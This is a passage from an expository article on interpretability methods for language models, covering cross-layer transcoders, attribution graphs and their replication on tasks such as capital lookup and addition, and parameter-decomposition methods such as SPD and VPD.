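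The Jacobian of a layer records this kind of information. It is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the toy model and the memorized feature have these Jacobians:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | model 1, feature 1 | model 0, feature 1 | model 0, feature 1 |
| Output 2 | model 0, feature 1 | model 1, feature 1 | model 0, feature 1 |
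| Output 3 | model 0, feature 1 | model 0, feature 1 | model 1, feature 1 |

When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorized feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly wrong. It is unclear how well this would work on a language model. Olah thinks superposition blurs a real layer's Jacobian, in which case a perfect match would copy the blur.

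The memorized feature is a false positive if it is read as a step in the model's computation. CLTs can also miss real steps. Suppose one layer computes whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the next layer computes whether both are true. A first-layer CLT feature can contribute directly to the second layer's output, so the CLT can produce the final answer straight from the inputs, skipping the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model of Boolean logic and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it.

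The loss above suggests why. A feature with a decoder vector of length 1 in each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features, one in each layer, have a total length of 2. If all these features are active enough for tanh to level off, the single feature adds half as much to the loss as the two separate ones.

There may be a similar case in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The CLT reduced the path to features in layer 1 and did not show the reinforcement. Its shorter account is much easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model works the way the per-layer transcoders show.

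### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a useful test because two methods have given different accounts of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They found that the activation for a number a is close to a helix, a line combined with several circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

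C is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each T can be pictured as a clock face with T positions, and the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, on the clock with ten positions, 36 falls at 6, which is 216°, and 59 falls at 9, which is 324°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which points to 5. On the clock with 100 positions, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, which points to 95.

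Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix by intervening on the model GPT-J. They gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix approximation for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard compression method with the same number of dimensions. So the helix keeps most of the information the model uses for addition. It did worse than the compression method on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the model probably uses more than the helix to represent numbers.

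Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found something more like a lookup table. One feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

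The sparsity penalty favours the lookup table. A clock face needs two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and for most digits both are nonzero. On the ten-position clock, the digit 1 is at 36°, with coordinates 0.81 and 0.59. A penalty on the sum of the strengths is 1.40 for these two coordinates, but 1 for a separate feature that means "ends in 1". Counting active features instead gives 2 for the coordinates and 1 for the separate feature. The transcoder therefore tends to learn ten separate features, and the loss has no term that keeps them in a circle. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures in this way.

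That doesn't make the lookup features false, because the original model may need something similar. A simple neuron adds up contributions from its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Pairing the same contributions differently gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, but at least one of them must also activate the neuron. So no such neuron can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this applies to the model's neurons as well as to CLT features, so both need an intermediate step.

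The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" is also periodic, with a period of ten. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, although some, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit that description.

More recent work on Llama-3.1-8B supports this view. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 addition neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total. These neurons fall into groups with different periods, and the model can still add fairly accurately with all the layer's other neurons switched off. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found features matching these neurons in three open transcoders. Removing the features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders did find parts that the model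 uses, but one sum would not show that those parts are periodic.

Even in arithmetic, the features were easy to misinterpret. Based on ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "6 plus 9". They found the error by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most topics have no complete set of inputs to check an interpretation against.

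### Comparing the designs

Transcoders usually do at least as well as SAEs in direct comparisons, though researchers still disagree about which is better for tracing computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that transcoders at least matched SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) found a larger advantage for transcoders in a small language model that allowed only eight active neurons per layer. Those neurons were mostly easy to interpret, so they could serve as the correct features. The transcoder's output directions had an average best cosine similarity of 0.71 to the neurons' true directions, compared with 0.47 for the SAE.

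This test suited transcoders unusually well because the model's MLP had almost the same form as the transcoder. The transcoder could have copied the MLP perfectly, but it fell well short. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that SAEs trained on MLP outputs may be a more promising basis for tracing computation, though they haven't tested this thoroughly.

CLTs generally do better than per-layer transcoders on the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output passes through features instead of unexplained error. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoder 0.37. Lindsey and colleagues found a smaller advantage on GPT-2, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters. But when Ameisen and colleagues changed activations and compared the effects, the two designs reproduced the direction of those effects about equally well,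 so the CLT's higher scores are not good evidence that it describes the model's mechanism more accurately.

Another design, the skip transcoder, adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output. This lowers the reconstruction error, but on GPT-2 it did not improve the replacement score in general, and on a small Llama model it helped less than a CLT did. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 skip transcoder to match the original model's predictions directly. The predictions got closer, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues trained for a high replacement score instead and got unstable, noisy results. A transcoder can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others, and none measures faithfulness directly.

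### Copies of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closer to measuring whether a transcoder describes the model's own computation. They compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the real MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means the two have the same pattern. The transcoder scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match one of the MLP's own neurons. They scored about 0.3 alone, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

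Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but in the later layers of many models they account for about half or more of all feature activity. They also reappear more reliably across seeds. Between two million-feature transcoders trained with different seeds, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had moved little from their random starting directions.

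Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the most active neurons worked worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but after they trained a simple linear correction, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This is awkward because researchers adopted SAEs and transcoders largely to get away from polysemantic neurons. The neurons were still worse at reconstructing the layer's output, so some of what transcoders capture seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

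The Jacobian test favours neuron features because the real Jacobian is built from neurons. A feature that combines many neurons could be real and still score badly, especially if Olah is right about superposition. Transcoders also find some concepts that neurons don't represent cleanly. In a test with 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such features. Their main results cover only per-layer transcoders, but in two open cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to look less like neurons.

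Removing a single feature often can't show whether the model uses it. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing most CLT features individually has no effect because they are redundant. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. A null result is therefore as hard to interpret as a weak result in the binding assay.

Changes to training may help transcoders describe the model's own computation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* adds a bridging loss to the training objective. Without it, the reconstruction error stayed low, but predictions became much worse when the adapters replaced only some of the layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's features to the directions of real neurons, which raised the share that resembled a neuron after training from 11% to 92%. That makes the dictionary less arbitrary,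 but they have not shown that it describes the layer's computation better.

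## Do attribution graphs give readings that others can confirm?

Other researchers have confirmed some simple readings, but there is much less evidence that they would independently reach the same detailed explanation. An attribution graph is a diagram of how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output on one prompt. The best-supported reading is that language models name the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by working out "Texas" first. Several groups have found this step in different models, and one group did so without using transcoders. But when Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced a circuit that earlier researchers had found by another method, its account only partly matched theirs.

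### How to build a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the model on a prompt and record its activations. They build the replacement model, with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in place of the MLPs, then freeze the attention pattern and normalization at their recorded values. The attention pattern sets how much each token takes from each earlier token, and normalization divides an activation by a measure of its overall size.

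Both normally depend on the activations in a complicated way. With both frozen, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants, so the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature, and w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection:

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

In this formula, d_{s,ℓ} is the direction that feature s adds to the output of layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that feature t reads, and J_ℓ is the frozen model's linear map between those two points. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's.

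The CLT does not reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the researchers add an error node for the difference at each layer and token. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains them. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the most likely outputs.

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the arrow between them has a value of 2. A "state" feature with strength 2 and weight 0.3 adds 0.6, and an error node adds 0.4. The total is 3, which becomes the strength of "Texas" if it is above that feature's threshold.

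A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the arrows and turn them into shares of each node's input. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 67% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and "Dallas" supplies another 10% directly, the total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.1, or about 0.43. For the whole graph, with all the shares in a matrix N, the calculation is

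B = N + N² + N³ + …

where N covers direct effects, N² covers effects through one intermediate node, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. For one acronym prompt, different pruning thresholds gave these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
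| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes or pruned nodes. Pruning a graph until it is small enough to read removes a good deal of what the full graph contains.

Finally, a person reads the features' labels and groups similar features into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one. They tried automatic clustering, but it could not produce all the groupings they needed. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours.

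### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using a CLT with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

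In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

All this describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also held in the original model by changing features there. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital.

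The most convincing test swapped one group of features for another. The researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap tested a specific prediction that could easily have failed, and checking the result requires no interpretation because it is the model's own answer. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

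#### What an intervention can confirm

Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of their other checks are trivial because the results are guaranteed to agree with the graph. A CLT feature affects many layers, so they apply a change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs within that range fixed apart from the change itself. A feature inside the range can then respond only through the direct connections already in the graph. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's output.

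The experimenters also have some freedom in running the test. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They change whole groups of features at once and check mainly whether the effects go in the expected direction. In a broader test, they removed single features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graph had predicted. So the graphs predict quite well which effects will be large, but they are far from exact.

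Labels add another source of error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that both seemed to mean "green" and were active when the model was asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other did nothing. When the model was asked for the hex code for green, however, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

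The Anthropic team then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 when it saw the usual evidence for labels, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. These results are preliminary and come from a small test, but they suggest that a person who groups features by their labels will often include some that have no effect on the answer.

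### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a rough estimate of how often they were satisfied, so it does not show how often a satisfying graph is wrong. Crick, by comparison, could count the binding assay's failures because he had a complete list of triplets and a fixed standard for a positive result.

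Error nodes sometimes prevent researchers from tracing what caused a model's response. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and it refused. They could not trace what had set off the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. In their five-organisation survey, Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often block the important paths.

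Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. For example, the model has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when it recognises a name. To explain why it invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why those features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This approach works only if the researcher already suspects which comparison to make.

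A third problem is that features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the CLT got larger. Grouping features by hand hides this problem on any one prompt but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

#### The missing attention step

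Freezing attention causes the most serious gap in attribution graphs. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. The same gap appears with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

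Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025 to deal with this. Each attention layer has many heads, and each head gives every pair of tokens a score for how much the later one should take from the earlier one. The score multiplies the two tokens' activations together through a fixed matrix W. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

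score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j v_iᵀ W v_j + remaining terms

The a's are feature strengths and the v's are feature directions. The subscript i marks the later token and j the earlier one. The remaining terms account for constants and reconstruction errors. The researchers list the largest pairs and record how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" for those heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Ameisen and colleagues had guessed at this mechanism earlier but could not test it with the original graphs.

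The extension makes other parts of the graph less reliable. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs at every layer. Effects through an MLP are then no longer linear, so an arrow may hold only for very small changes around that prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens. A later design from the research group OpenMOSS keeps transcoders and adds a sparse replacement for attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026) used this design to rebuild the Dallas graph on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

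### Rerunning the tool

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiments, but they can run the same method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a free library for this about two months after the original papers. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, with two of the original researchers as mentors. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make a graph from a prompt.

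By the August 2025 survey, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that making a graph using only the 7,500 most influential features takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

But this sort of replication doesn't prove much. Once the model, transcoder and prompt are fixed, the graph is the result of a calculation, so a second person who runs the same code should get the same graph. Rerunning the code can reveal a software mistake or a misreported result, but not an error that the transcoder introduces every time, like the one the acid wash introduced with poly-A.

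Replications with separately written software are better evidence, and there are at least two. EleutherAI, a research organisation, released its own library, and Goodfire wrote its own code. The survey says that these replications reproduced many of the original findings, although the small models they used had less interesting behaviour to explain. Several of its authors had also worked on the original method, so the survey is not an independent assessment.

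### Reaching the same explanation

The Dallas example has the best record of independent confirmation. The survey reported that Gemma-2 (2B) also goes through "Texas" while using shortcuts. Patel and colleagues extended the test to 100 prompts about US states and other countries, using the same model. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, rather than a person to describe and group the features.

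The result contained a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of 100 cases. In two others, people checking by hand found relevant features that the language model had missed, and in the last, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their strength raised it. Both effects held even for prompts that the model had originally answered wrongly.

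This makes it unlikely that the Dallas prompt was a lucky choice. The test is still fairly easy, because the researchers knew which state or country to look for and counted a success when its name matched a group's label.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced effects between the model's own MLP neurons instead of using a transcoder, so their graphs did not depend on a learned dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. Like the transcoder method, theirs freezes attention and normalization, so both could share any errors this causes.

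Their paper also tested how many neurons a graph needs. On sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Earlier researchers had found neurons much less suitable, partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the activations inside it. Switching to those activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

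Neuron and transcoder graphs can differ even when the model and prompt are the same. Patel and colleagues ran their grouping method on both for the 100 capital prompts. It put 60% of transcoder features into groups but only 22% of neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph did not. The neurons may have lacked a clear Vermont signal, or the language model may have failed to recognise it, so this case doesn't show which graph was more accurate.

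Addition was a harder test of whether a second reader would reach the same explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts to see whether it would find anything similar. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign".

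Those groups' labels nevertheless did well on automatic tests. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked the one feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time. So a graph can have accurate labels without explaining how the model adds. Patel and colleagues suggest that their method is too coarse, since it ignores the arrows between features and the tokens on which the features are active.

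#### A circuit that was already known

Goodfire chose a task that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 usually continues with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. They combined results from many prompts and used a series of careful interventions.

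Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how the company trained its own CLT with 589,824 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers picked out influential features, then changed the starting year through about 100 values to see how each feature affected the possible answers. These were some of the features they examined:

| Feature | Starting years for which it matters | Effect on the answer |
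|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Promotes large numbers, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Promotes numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Promotes numbers around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Promotes even numbers |

The most influential features promote larger numbers, which partly agrees with the earlier account. But feature 425104 hardly depends on the starting year and can wrongly promote 62 after 90. Feature 349410 looks like an entry in a lookup table, and feature 402486 works against the correct answer. The preference for even numbers has no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

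The text examples did not always match these effects either. From its examples, feature 425104 seemed to pick out the largest year in a sequence, but its measured effect was nearly the same for every starting year. Goodfire doesn't know why. One possible reason is that the calculation considers each feature alone, although features work together in the model. The researchers also warn that this way of measuring effects was designed for ordinary model parts and may not suit CLT features.

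This replication is valuable because Goodfire did not simply adopt the answer it expected. The model was the same, but the earlier account came from a different instrument. If both accounts are correct at different levels of description, someone still needs to show how the narrow features add up to the general rule. If they conflict, the CLT is the more obvious place to look for the error, because its sparsity penalty favours narrow features. The comparison can't show which possibility is right, partly because Goodfire selected its features from one prompt.

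### A record of one prompt

The survey calls attribution graphs "execution traces", or records of what happened on one occasion. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. By studying many sums together, researchers found the circular pattern in how models represent numbers. Biologists didn't need to pool cases this way to decipher the genetic code, because a codon's meaning hardly depends on its context.

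Some parts of a graph carry over to other prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment on 100 prompts each. The less important features varied a lot from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is encouraging for finding the main features behind a concept, but less so for finding a complete circuit.

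Automation could make it practical to study many more prompts. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, used a language model to choose the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers, although the passage had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork", and longer samples gave "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

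AI agents can now attempt replications too. Lin and colleagues describe a system by Zach Goldfine that lets a coding agent such as Claude Code replicate an interpretability paper on a small open model and submit the results for review. Goldfine's first draft replication used six open models to test Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, and did not cover attribution graphs. Agents that use the existing library will mostly be rerunning the tool. They would be more useful training new transcoders, or testing an explanation with a method its authors did not use.

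### Small changes and different seeds

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies a reason that graphs can mispredict interventions even over a single layer. Li studied graphs between TopK SAEs in two small models, Pythia 70M and 160M. An ordinary graph assumes that a TopK SAE will keep the same k features after an intervention.

Suppose k = 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The SAE keeps the two highest, so the strengths are 5.0, 3.1 and 0. An intervention then lowers the middle score by 0.2. The ordinary graph predicts strengths of 5.0, 2.9 and 0, but the third feature now outranks the second, so the second switches off, the third switches on, and the real strengths are 5.0, 0 and 3.0.

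Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of publicly available sparse autoencoders. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change in feature strengths.

Li's solution is to predict the new scores and then apply the TopK rule again. On one pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. On a fast graphics processor, though, running the model again was 3.5 times as fast as this method for the number of interventions Li timed.

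The new method predicted features better than the ordinary graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted feature strengths back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 with the new method and 0.146 with the ordinary graph, while assuming no effect gave 0.237. When features switch on and off, the SAE's copy of the activation changes more than the activation itself does. A change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test left that change out. Some of the switching therefore comes from the SAE and doesn't reflect an equally large change in the model.

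Li also compared graphs from SAEs trained with different seeds, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a prediction no better than a blank graph. Matching features one to one scored only 0.22. Describing each feature as a combination of several features from the other SAE raised the score to 0.57, which means that much of the information was in both graphs but in a different form.

The cutoff caused some of the remaining disagreement. Combinations of features from one SAE could reproduce 0.85 of the graph for the features active in the other. This fell to 0.47 when Li allowed only the first SAE's active features. Adding back the tenth of its inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. Two laboratories using different seeds could therefore draw graphs with different nodes even when their SAEs contain much of the same information.

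These numbers don't transfer directly to CLT graphs. Li's graphs connect SAEs, and the arrows pass through the model's real MLPs. In a CLT graph, the features replace the MLPs, so the arrows have a different meaning. Li's models were also very small.

The selection rule matters as well. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU, so a feature still jumps to zero when it drops just below its threshold. CLT graphs can therefore have the same kind of jump, but another feature doesn't automatically take the dropped one's place the way one does with TopK. Li defined the margin for JumpReLU but did not measure how often features cross it. With ReLU, which has no jump, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. Goodfire's CLT used ReLU, so this problem probably doesn't explain much of its disagreement with the earlier study.

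The result about seeds is probably more relevant to CLTs, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found few shared features between per-layer transcoders with different seeds. They also found that widening a transcoder added few new stable features, so a larger dictionary may not solve the problem. The direct test would be to train several CLTs that differ only in their seeds, build graphs for the same prompts, and have people each write an explanation without seeing one another's graphs.

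## Can a model's weights be split into a complete list of parts?

Researchers have come fairly close with one small language model, but they get quite different parts when they repeat the work with a different random seed. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Goodfire used it on a model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 parts in use. Allowing more parts did not increase that number. Another group tried the method on larger models and found the parts barely interpretable.

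### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind of matrix has one direction that it reads, v, and one that it writes, u. It multiplies the input by v entry by entry, adds up the results, and outputs u scaled by that total. Mathematicians write this as uvᵀ and call it a rank-one matrix. Any weight matrix W is a sum of such parts, plus a remainder Δ for whatever they miss:

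W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The difficulty is that every matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. In the toy example, French is at (1, 0) and dogs is at (0, 1). A matrix that passes every activation on unchanged can be split into one part that reads and writes French and another that reads and writes dogs. It can also be split into one part that reads and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another that reads and writes (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs add up to the same matrix.

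The two splits differ in how many parts each text needs. For a French text with no dogs, the activation is (1, 0). The dog part's input is 0, so only the French part affects the output. In the other split, the two parts' inputs are 0.6 and −0.8, and the output is wrong if either part is missing. If most texts have only one of the two features, the split into French and dogs needs fewer parts per text, which is the kind of split parameter decomposition looks for.

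The AI safety organisation Apollo Research published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each part had as many parameters as the whole network, and only the few most influential parts could be active on any input. APD mostly succeeded on toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed separate mechanisms together.

In June 2025 Goodfire released stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), saying that earlier methods were too brittle and required too much computation to use beyond toy models. SPD uses rank-one parts, which are much smaller than those in earlier methods, and trains a second network to predict which parts are necessary for each input.

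Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried SPD on GPT-2 with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two parts made the model much less likely to name the right sport. They also noticed that when a decomposition covers so little of a model's behaviour, training it can add new computation to the unused parts. The parts can therefore sum to the model's original weights and still include mechanisms the model never had.

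### Why random removal was too lenient

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced Goodfire's current method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It trains the parts to meet four conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded parts leaves the output the same.
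- Each part is simple.

As in SPD, a second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The experimenters then multiply each part by a number m that can lie anywhere from g to 1:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

A part with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importances and changes in the model's predictions when W′ replaces W. It also penalises parts that are important for many inputs, because even a rank-one part can combine unrelated jobs.

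There are too many combinations of multipliers to test them all, so SPD picked them at random, which can miss serious errors. Suppose the second network marks 100 parts as unneeded, but 50 of them each raise the score of the right word by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 doesn't change the score. With random multipliers, these effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. But keeping the 50 that raise the score and removing the 50 that lower it moves the score by 5.

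VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the multipliers that damage the output most. The adversary can change only what the second network has marked as unneeded, so if the output gets much worse, some of those marks are probably wrong.

The adversary also helps prevent memorization. A decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, each producing the right output for its own text. This would work as long as only one part was on at a time. When the adversary turns on several at once, they interfere with one another and the output is wrong.

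### About 10,000 parts

The Goodfire team trained a four-layer language model on general text and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into parts, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, a token needed 205 of them.

To see how much of the model the parts capture, the team measured how well it predicts text with different parts switched on. Lower loss is better, and the last column shows how far through its training the original model had reached the same loss:

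| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

All the parts together reproduce the model almost perfectly. The 205 needed parts alone perform only as well as the model did about an eighth of the way through training. Most improvement comes early in training, so the gap is smaller than it sounds, but the 205 parts clearly miss some of what the model has learned.

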